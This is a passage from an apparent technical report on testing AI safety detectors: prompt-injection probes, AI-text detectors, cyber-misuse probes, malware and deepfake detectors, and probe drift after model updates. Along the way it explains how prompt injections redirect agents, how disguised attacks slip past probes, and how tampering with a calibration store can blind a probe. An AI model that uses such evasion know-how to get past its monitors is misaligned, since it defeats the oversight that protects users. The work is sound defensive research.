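Developers can also train on matched cases, and Kale and Vishwanath (2026) measured how much this helps in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's request. Probes are usually trained on conversations that contain an attack. The harmful examples come from just after the agent reads the injected text, and the harmless ones come from other moments in the same conversations.

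Position in the conversation and text length therefore predict the label. A classifier that used only seven such features, and no activations, had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test.

Kale and Vishwanath built several matched cases for each attack. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injected text. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. Another harmless case replaces the attack with an instruction addressed to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. A plain-text version keeps the attacker's request but removes the formatting.

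The researchers then trained another set of probes on the usual data plus clean twins, look-alikes and plain-text attacks. The table gives the median share of cases that the probes for six language models flagged at the default threshold. "New" means that the application, such as banking or travel booking, was not in the probes' training data.

| Test case | Usual data, familiar | Matched data, familiar | Usual data, new | Matched data, new |
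|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |

The harmless cases show that the usual probes flagged nearly everything at that point in a conversation. A developer who tested only attacks with the formatting removed would have missed this, because the probes still flagged 98% of them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly uses controlled test sets to show that defences against prompt injection often respond to text that merely looks like an attack.

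Each type of harmless example added to the training data mainly reduced the classifier's reliance on the cue that type shared with the attacks. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on them from 57% to 22% but left 89% of look-alikes flagged. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on them from 96% to 12% but left 37% of clean twins flagged. The starting classifier was better than the usual one, which accounts for some of the overall improvement in the table.

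The improvement came with a drop in detection in new applications, where the new probes caught only 58% of plain-text attacks. Much of this drop came from the threshold, because all scores were lower in those applications. The new probes still ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the usual probes did, with an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.78. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of normal material in the training applications, the new probes caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in new applications, and the usual probes caught 80%. Results varied across the six language models, and both kinds of probe were weak for one of them.

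The new probes may still rely on a cue left in the data. Within each application, the simulated attacks reuse the same attacker's account, such as a single bank account, so a probe could score well in familiar applications by detecting that account.

### How to find neighbouring sources

A developer can start by listing the people who produce the proxy for harmless reasons. For cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues include questions about past breaches, requests to check code for weaknesses, and questions from computer security students. They also include long conversations that begin like a gradual attack but never become malicious. For the nuclear classifier, the list might contain physics students, reactor operators, patients awaiting a scan with a radioactive tracer, novelists, and arms control researchers.

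The next step is to collect cases from each group, preferably written by its members, because a language model's imitation of a physics student may leave out whatever triggers the false alarms.

Each group needs its own false positive rate, with an interval to show how uncertain it is. If the detector flags a proportion p of n independent cases, a common choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

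where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. XSTest has 25 safe questions of each type. If a detector flags three of them, its false positive rate for that type is 12%, but the interval runs from 4% to 30%. With 36 alerts on 300 cases, the rate is again 12% and the interval is 9% to 16%. The developer can then combine the groups' rates with their shares of real traffic, using the weighted sum described earlier.

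If a group has a high false-alarm rate, the developer should remove the suspected cue from its cases and run the detector again. Suppose the detector flags 20 of 100 pieces of nuclear coursework. After the developer replaces the isotope names with neutral words, 16 of the 20 alerts disappear and one new alert appears. If the edit had no systematic effect, each of these 17 changes would be equally likely to remove an alert or add one, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 1 would occur less than once in 3,000 trials. The isotope names therefore probably matter. But any edit can disturb a detector, so the developer should also replace some unrelated words for comparison.

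The same edit is worth making to harmful cases. If their alerts disappear too, the detector was also relying on isotope names for its correct alerts, and telling it to ignore those names would make it miss real harm.

Once the detector is in use, reviewers can check a random sample of its alerts and record who triggered the false ones. The developer adds any group that keeps turning up to the list and collects more of its cases for the next round of tests.

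### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text are known to raise false alarms on writing by people using a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study, the detectors mistook more than half of these essays for AI-generated text but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) adds that Chinese students wrote the TOEFL essays and that one detector flagged nearly 98% of them.

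The likely proxy was low perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Language models tend to write predictable text, but people with a limited vocabulary can too. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors misclassified had lower perplexity than the rest.

A comparison between exam essays and school essays can't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the topics and the writers' ages also differ. Liang and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to edit the essays. False alarms fell when it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and rose when it simplified the eighth-graders' words. The fall is stronger evidence that vocabulary matters, because detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often even though an AI had edited them. The rise might instead reflect ChatGPT's real involvement.

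The researchers also changed the cue while keeping the text AI-generated. They had ChatGPT write college admission essays and then revise them to use more literary language. The detection rate fell from up to 100% to at most 13%.

Human editors make a cleaner test possible. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic manuscripts, with versions that professional editors had revised for an editing company. The author and content stay the same within each pair, and company policy forbids rewriting by AI. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors with their default settings. These are the false positive rates on documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treat as free of AI writing:

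| Detector | Original flagged | Edited flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Four detectors based on simple word statistics | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |

Four detectors almost never flagged these writers' work, so false alarms on non-native English are not inevitable. But every document in this test had a human author, so a detector that never raised an alert would look just as good. Choosing between the four would require knowing their detection rates on AI-written manuscripts at the same thresholds.

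The six detectors with rates above 88% flagged nearly everything, before and after editing. Their thresholds may be unsuitable for academic prose. Park and colleagues also had no manuscripts that native speakers wrote themselves, so they can't show whether the detectors flag non-native writers more often.

The results for MAGE, LastDE+ and Fast-DetectGPT are more informative about style. Editing towards native English made MAGE less likely to flag a document, as Liang and colleagues' results would suggest, but made the other two more likely to flag it. The size of these effects is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives a fall of 13.0 percentage points for MAGE for the same period, instead of 9.1. Only seven of the 13 detectors had score changes large enough to matter in practice.

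One of the three researchers works for the editing company, which also supplied the data. The study includes no commercial detectors, so it can't show whether a university should trust the one it pays for.

The relation between non-native writing and perplexity also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) finds that essays by non-native speakers of Czech have higher entropy, a related measure of unpredictability, than essays by native speakers. A detector that flags predictable text would then put native writers at greater risk of a false alarm. A school can't assume that the 2023 result, or its reverse, applies to its own detector and students.

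*BAID* (2025) tests detectors for seven kinds of bias, including age, dialect, formality and political leaning.

### Neighbours that nobody listed

A detector can pass every matched test and still raise false alarms on a group that the tests left out. Röttger and colleagues describe XSTest as having "negative predictive power", meaning that failing it reveals a weakness but passing it is not proof of general strength. Its prompts are short English questions, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a detector handles long conversations.

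Tsatsos shows how much the choice of look-alikes can matter. On held-out groups of XSTest prompts, his probes for four language models had mean AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. The probes therefore seemed to have learned to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that contain alarming words.

He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, together with toxic ones. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's to 0.64. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca requests. Some of the flagged prompts may be harmful, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process. Even so, a developer who had tested only on XSTest and Alpaca would have expected far fewer false alarms.

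Kale and Vishwanath's results show a similar gap. None of their probes were trained on harmless instructions addressed to people, and in familiar applications the improved probes flagged 33% of these, compared with 11% of the look-alikes that resembled their training data. They found the problem because they included such instructions in the test. They note that real emails and documents are full of them.

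## Tests that imitate the conditions of deployment

A developer who knows roughly how people will use a system can build a test set for each kind of use and measure the detector's errors on each. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in January 2026 for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, as it processes a user's prompt. Google drew on this work to put misuse probes into the public version of Gemini.

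Cyberattacks are a difficult subject because attackers and defenders need much the same help. The Frontier Model Forum writes in its industry report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses in software, but the same abilities could help attackers exploit them. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code could come from either side. Ordinary programming requests, which are far more common, also look somewhat similar.

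### Nine test sets

Four of the test sets contain only harmless inputs. One has short, ordinary coding prompts, and another surrounds such prompts with so much code that the average input exceeds 900,000 tokens. The other two contain the hard negatives mentioned earlier. One of these has short security questions that experts chose and labelled, and the other has invented conversations that only resemble a gradual attack.

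The other five contain attacks: short requests, conversations that become malicious over several turns, harmful requests inside very long inputs, and two collections of attacks disguised to avoid detection.

The researchers kept the long inputs and the disguised attacks out of the training data. They included conversations, but only 41 of the training attacks developed over several turns, compared with 1,928 short attacks. They also discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the request inside each one matched a request in the training data.

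They set each probe's threshold on yet another dataset. The ordinary prompts used for this step were unrelated to coding, while the short ordinary prompts in the test were all about coding. If both had come from the same source, the false positive rate in the test would almost automatically have been close to the intended rate.

Other studies show why this precaution matters. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out an attacker's hidden instructions. Thresholds meant to produce a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% in the test. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested probes for detecting AI agents that secretly work together, and its false-alarm rates were closer to the targets. With a threshold set on wording absent from the probe's training data, the rate was 1.0% for a 1% target and 5.6%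 for a 5% target.

### Weighing the errors against each other

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read each prompt along with instructions to classify it, with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
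| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |

Neither is better throughout. To choose thresholds and rank the detectors, the researchers combined all the error rates into one weighted error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Their published scores fit this formula:

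weighted error = (50a + 5m + 2h) / 57

Here a is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary prompts, m is the average miss rate on the five sets of attacks, and h is the average false positive rate on the two sets of hard negatives. For Flash, a is 0.5%, m is 11.5% and h is 16.9%, which gives a weighted error of 2.04%. The selected probe has a weighted error of 2.64%. Missed attacks account for about half of each score despite their smaller weight, because the miss rates are much higher than the false positive rates on ordinary traffic.

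The weights reflect a value judgement about how many false alarms are worth tolerating to catch one more attack. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 attacks. One point of false alarms is then about 10,000 prompts, and ten points of misses are 100 attacks, so a missed attack counts as 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the prompts are attacks, ten points of misses are a single attack, which counts as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how common attacks are to judge whether the weights are reasonable. Kramár and colleagues justify their weights partly on the grounds that attacks are rare, but don't give a figure for how rare they are.

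They give hard negatives a low weight because they consider it acceptable to flag a harmless security question now and then. That choice disadvantages security professionals and students. Another possible defense of the low weight is that such questions are uncommon. If all false alarms were equally bad, weights of 50 and 2 would suit traffic in which about 4% of harmless prompts are hard negatives.

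The traffic mix also determines which detector raises fewer false alarms. On short prompts, Flash raises fewer than the selected probe if security questions make up less than about 5% of harmless traffic, but more if their share is higher. The better detector for a general chatbot may therefore not be the better one for a security company's coding assistant.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the selected probe had a weighted error of 0.88% and beat Flash, at 1.32%. The probe flagged only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.71% of short attacks. They considered the miss rates too high and raised the weight to 5, which lowered the probe's threshold and put Flash ahead. Flash has no threshold to adjust, so its verdicts were the same under both weights. They publish both sets of results, so readers can see how much the ranking depends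 on the weights.

### Why long inputs defeat an average

The simplest probe in the study, which averages over all the tokens, missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe caught two.

For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring them gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Suppose an alert requires an average above 0, each token of a harmful request scores 3, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request on its own averages 3 and raises an alert. Surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code, the same request still scores 3 per token, but the average over the whole input is −0.9996, so there is no alert.

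Using the highest-scoring token instead solves this problem, because the request's best token scores 3 however much code surrounds it. But every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by accident, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. At 900,000 tokens, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, which neighbouring words are not. Gao applies the same reasoning to an agent that attempts a task several times. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. If the attempts are not independent, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

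Both problems appear in the results of Kramár and colleagues:

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest single tokens | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
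| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

Learned weights let a probe emphasize suspicious tokens, but the weights have to add up to 1 across the whole input, so hundreds of thousands of code tokens can outweigh a short request even if each has a tiny weight. *Speculative Probing* (2026) uses a single-token design called MultiMax as a baseline and describes it as built to prevent this dilution. The MultiMax probe in the table searches for the highest-scoring token 20 times, each time with a different set of weights, and adds up the results. It flagged 82.14% of ordinary long prompts, while a version with fewer sets flagged 7.76%.

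The selected probe computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token is therefore averaged with nine others, and text outside the window can't dilute a harmful request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, smooth scores for a similar reason in a probe for Anthropic's Claude models. In training, they average over 16 tokens so that one accidental spike can't get a whole conversation classified as harmful. In use, they keep a running average that gives older tokens less weight, because it requires storing only one number.

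Training on long inputs also works. When Kramár and colleagues trained the learned-weight design this way, it missed 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of ordinary long prompts, but training took 22 times as much compute.

An ordinary held-out test would probably not have revealed the difference between these designs. The researchers also tested them with an open model, Gemma 2 9B, on public datasets whose training and test cases came from the same source. In those tests, the learned-weight design ranked at or very near the top, slightly ahead of the ten-token window. Those results make it look like an excellent choice, but its weakness appears when it is tested on long inputs.

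### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking the same prompts with a language model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one of Kramár's co-authors nevertheless recommends a language model for most classification jobs, and names low cost and speed among the reasons to use a probe instead. A developer can also combine the two by having a probe screen everything first, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

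Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one raise an alert, and the language model decides the rest. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model and raises the cost.

One combination of a probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The researchers give two figures for the share of prompts that Flash checked in the setting with the lowest error, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. A combination can have a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone because the two make different mistakes. For example, the selected probe wrongly flags fewer security questions, while Flash misses fewer attacks that develop over several turns.

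The gain over Flash is uncertain. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers chose the best setting using the test results. They think this is acceptable because they chose only one number this way, but a fresh test set would be more convincing.

The second stage also can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. If the first stage were the averaging probe, most long attacks would probably score too low to reach Flash. The first stage therefore has to work under every condition the system will face, even though a better classifier runs after it.

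In Anthropic's version, a second classifier examines the exchange whenever the probe's score passes a threshold, and the final score is 55% the probe's and 45% the classifier's. Because a high probe score only triggers this second check, the developers can set the threshold low and tolerate many false alarms at that stage. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% more computation.

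### How closely the tests resemble real use

The long inputs are artificial. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini recall public code related to a request, then placed the request before the code, after it or, for some attacks, just before its last block. Each harmful input is therefore a short, explicit request surrounded by harmless text, and a maximum works better than an average on such inputs. A real user might spread an attack over a long working session in which no ten tokens look suspicious, and the selected probe's 3.03% miss rate is weak evidence about that case. Its 26.25% miss rate on attacks over several turns suggests that it could miss many such attacks, although those conversations are also invented and the probe had very few to learn from.

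Some of the test sets are also small. The false positive rates on short hard negatives are consistent with a set of 149 questions, of which the selected probe flagged 10 and Flash flagged 21. The Wilson intervals overlap, at about 4% to 12% for the probe and 9% to 21% for Flash. However, both detectors were tested on the same questions, so comparing their results question by question might show more clearly whether the difference is real.

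The error bars on the overall scores are wide, and those for the probes measure something different from Flash's. The researchers trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data. A probe's error bar shows how much its test score might change if they repeated this process. Flash's error bar covers only the chance variation from having a limited number of test prompts, which the probes' error bars leave out. Because the validation data contained only short prompts, the researchers couldn't use it to tell which versions would work well on long ones, and the version that scored best on the test was often much better than the one they had kept.

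The selected probe beat the plain average in every simulated repetition, which is clear enough evidence to reject the plain average. The results don't show which of the better designs is best. The selected probe beat a design from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs step by step, in only 51% of repetitions. AlphaEvolve's search also used some long inputs as feedback, so such inputs were less new to its design. Kramár and colleagues write that one probe outperforms all the language models, but in their main results both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower weighted errors than that probe.

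Deliberate evasion remains unsolved. In one collection of disguised attacks, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the detector.

They publish no error rates from Gemini's real traffic, so nobody outside Google can compare the test results with performance in use. Anthropic's figures allow a limited comparison. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Claude's real traffic, the first flagged 0.073% and the second 0.038%. WildChat was a usable guide, but it overstated the second system's flag rate by more than a factor of two.

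In December 2025 the team ran its newer two-stage system on real traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, including any false alarms. If nearly all traffic was harmless, the false positive rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, but the precision could still have been anything from 0% to 100%. The flag rate also doesn't show how many attacks the system missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a sample of the 99.95% of traffic it didn't flag.

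## Tests on later data and the interval between checks

Even a test set that closely imitates deployment reflects how people used the system when the developer built the test. An unchanged detector can still get worse afterwards. The harmful cases may change, or harmless cases may start to contain the proxy, as when a news event fills ordinary conversations with nuclear terms. The developer may also update the language model whose activations a probe uses.

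Some harmful cases change over time, such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

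In AI-text detection, human writing seems to be drifting towards the style that detectors use as a proxy for AI authorship. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) finds that "is" and "are" are gradually becoming rarer in the abstracts of research papers, and attributes this to the influence of language models. People who pick up a chatbot's style will look more like a chatbot to a detector. Park and colleagues found that one detector's false positive rate on manuscripts rose by 3.7 percentage points after language models became common. Some of the later manuscripts may contain AI writing, so part of the rise could be correct alerts.

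### Training on the past and testing on the future

A random split hides these changes because it puts cases from every period in both the training and test sets. The detector may learn an attack from a June example and then be tested on a near-copy from May. In a time-ordered split, every training case is older than every test case, just as the training data would be older than the cases the detector checks in use.

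Researchers who study malware (malicious software) worked out how much this matters. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. For the random split, they divided the apps into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. For the time-ordered split, they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high:

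F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

| Split | Malware in training and test sets | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time-ordered | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time-ordered | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The researchers estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malware. At that share, the time-ordered split cut DREBIN's F1 by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training set, but new families keep appearing when a detector is in use.

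The other source of inflated scores is an unrealistic share of malware. With 90% malware, the time-ordered scores look excellent, but a detector that flagged every app would have a precision of 90%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 0.95. DREBIN did slightly worse. An unrealistic share of malware can therefore hide almost all of the decline.

Pendlebury and colleagues also require harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period. If the malware is older, a detector can learn to separate the two groups by age, using functions that only newer versions of Android offer. When the researchers took harmless apps and malware from different periods, MaMaDroid's F1 was 0.65, about twice its score in a realistic test.

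To summarise decline in one number, they introduced the area under time, or AUT. They compute F1 for each month of the test period, average each pair of neighbouring months, and average the results. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give pair averages of 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, and a third detector, based on deep learning, had 0.64. But DREBIN was better for the first few months, so a company that retrains often might prefer it. AUT should cover the same length of time that a detector will go without retraining.

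### How current malware detectors hold up

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained several standard detectors on the first two years. These are the average results for one of them, LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 (held out) | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
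| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

F1 varied widely from year to year, partly because some years had little malware. The miss rate doesn't depend on how common malware is, and it still rose from under 2% to 64%. The false positive rate meanwhile halved, so anyone who judged the detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

Updates slow the decline but don't always stop it. *MARD* (2026) reports that one detector, DroidEvolver, caught 78% of malware from 2018 but only 8% from 2021. Another, which requests labels for selected new apps and learns from them, kept an F1 of about 90% from 2017 to 2019 but fell to 71% in 2021. *HYDRA* (2026) reports F1 between 90% and 95% on recent apps for detectors that receive small batches of new labels, but it had to use a looser definition of malware to find enough recent examples. Under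 the stricter definition in its main experiments, F1 ranged from 50% to 96%. *HYDRA* attributes the narrower range on recent apps to noisy labels.

Some newer systems examine what an app's code does instead of learning which features usually accompany malware. *From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) proposes one such system, which had an F1 of 92% on later apps, compared with 60% to 83% for four learned detectors. DREBIN, the best of those four, flagged only 3.3% of harmless apps in that test, but it flagged 65% of harmless apps that have legitimate reasons to use sensitive functions. Testing a detector on later data therefore doesn't replace testing it on harmless apps that resemble malware.

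A time-ordered test can also mislead. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two datasets that cover the same years and follow all of Pendlebury's rules. Five detectors consistently scored higher on one than on the other. The datasets differ in how they date apps, which app stores they draw on, and how many antivirus programs must flag an app before it counts as malware. Requiring more programs to flag an app may leave only malware that is easy to detect.

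Dates are a problem because old malware keeps coming back. If researchers order apps by creation date, a malicious app from 2014 that reappears in 2018 counts as a 2014 app, although a detector in use would encounter it in 2018. Attackers can also change the creation date. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app appeared in a store. They also warn of "temporal luck", in which a detector looks good because of where the researchers happened to divide the timeline. Testing with several dividing dates would reduce this risk. Of the malware datasets they surveyed, 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

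### Deepfakes from real circulation

Deepfakes are images, recordings or videos generated or altered with AI, and they change as the tools improve. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as possible fakes in 2024. The material came from social media and users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service.

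The researchers tested three open-source detectors for each medium. Compared with the older datasets on which developers had tested these detectors, they report average falls in AUROC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. (The three video detectors in their main comparison fell by about 41%.) Because 0.5 is guessing, a fall of this size wipes out most of a detector's ability. The table follows the open-source detector that did best after retraining, and adds the best commercial product:

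| AUROC | Older datasets | 2024 material | After retraining on 2024 material | Best commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The passage of time explains only part of the fall. People tended to submit material that they couldn't judge for themselves, so the fakes in the collection are probably harder to detect than the average fake in circulation. The collection also contains background music, text on images and many languages, which older datasets often lack. But new generation techniques also contributed. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, and retraining narrowed this gap to 5%.

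The detectors were retrained on 60% of the 2024 collection and tested on the rest, so their improved scores show that detectors can adapt to one year's material, but not how the retrained detectors would do on the next year's. The audio results also favour existing commercial detectors, because when the labellers couldn't trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it sounded fake and at least two such detectors agreed.

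No commercial product reached 90% accuracy, the level the researchers consider a lower bound for human analysts. They infer that bound from how often their labellers disagreed, not from testing analysts against known answers.

Detectors have shown similar drops in performance on newer collections. *DF26* (2026) tested two detectors that look for inconsistencies between video frames. Their AUROCs were 0.943 and 0.923 on an established benchmark but 0.498 and 0.631 on videos from recent generators. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) set seven detectors to a false positive rate of 5%. On average they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the generated videos, depending on the generator, which is close to the 5% that flagging videos at random at the same rate would catch.

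### When the monitored model changes

Probes can also fail when the model they monitor changes, even if users behave the same way. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models and then modified the models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations but in a different form.

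AUROC can also stay the same while a detector becomes unusable. If an update adds the same amount to every score, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless prompts exceed the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using probes for harmful prompts, each set to flag 1% of harmless ones. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Duan's AUROC-based criteria flagged none of the 18 comparisons.

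The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. Most of these replaced a basic language model with a version trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than a typical product update. In nine other comparisons, between versions or training stages that mostly already had instruction training, the rate doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

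When version 0.2 of Mistral's 7B Instruct model replaced version 0.1, false alarms almost disappeared, but the detection rate also fell from 74% to 37%, which is the more worrying result.

Shire and Kim found an easy fix, which is to keep a store of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the first nine comparisons, this brought the false positive rate back to within a few percent of its target. The store needs protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who replaces ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones can push the threshold so high that the probe flags at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

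### How often to test, and on how many cases

Many organisations test detectors on a schedule. Repeating a fixed test is useful after an update to the monitored model. But if the detector, the model and the test set are all unchanged, the score will be the same as last time even if conditions in the field have changed, because the test set still contains the old attacks and proxies. The developer needs fresh cases to detect such a change.

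If the developer tests every T months and a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, the fault lasts T/2 months on average before the next test, and T at most. With yearly tests, the average is six months. If the detector screens 100,000 harmless conversations a day and the fault raises its false positive rate from 1% to 2%, it produces an average of about 180,000 extra false alarms before the next yearly test. With monthly tests, the average is about 15,000.

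This assumes that the next test detects the fault. Suppose the developer draws 1,000 fresh harmless cases and investigates if 16 or more raise an alert. At a false positive rate of 1%, the expected number of alerts is 10, and chance produces 16 or more just under 5% of the time. At a rate of 2%, the expected number is 20, and the test detects the rise about 85% of the time. So about 1,000 cases are enough to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%, if the developer knows the original rate well. If the developer estimated the original rate from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,800 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes ten times as many cases.

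With only 300 cases, the developer would have to investigate at seven alerts to keep the same limit on chance results, and would notice the rise only 39% of the time. If each test notices a fault with probability q, an average of 1/q − 1 tests fail first, and each failure adds T months:

average duration = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

With 1,000 cases, the fault stays in place for an average of about two-thirds of T, the interval between tests. With 300 cases, the average is about twice T, or about two years if the test is yearly.

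More frequent tests also produce more false warnings. Even if nothing changes, a monthly test with a 5% chance of a false warning has a 46% chance of giving at least one in a year. The developer can check a warning by drawing a second sample before changing anything.

Missed harm is harder to test for. To notice a miss rate rising from 5% to 10%, a developer needs roughly 150 harmful cases. If 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 150,000 conversations.

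A fixed schedule of checks works poorly when the developer knows that something is about to change. An AI company can test its probes on an updated model before releasing it, instead of waiting for the next scheduled check. Duan recommends doing this by default after fine-tuning.

### What to watch between tests

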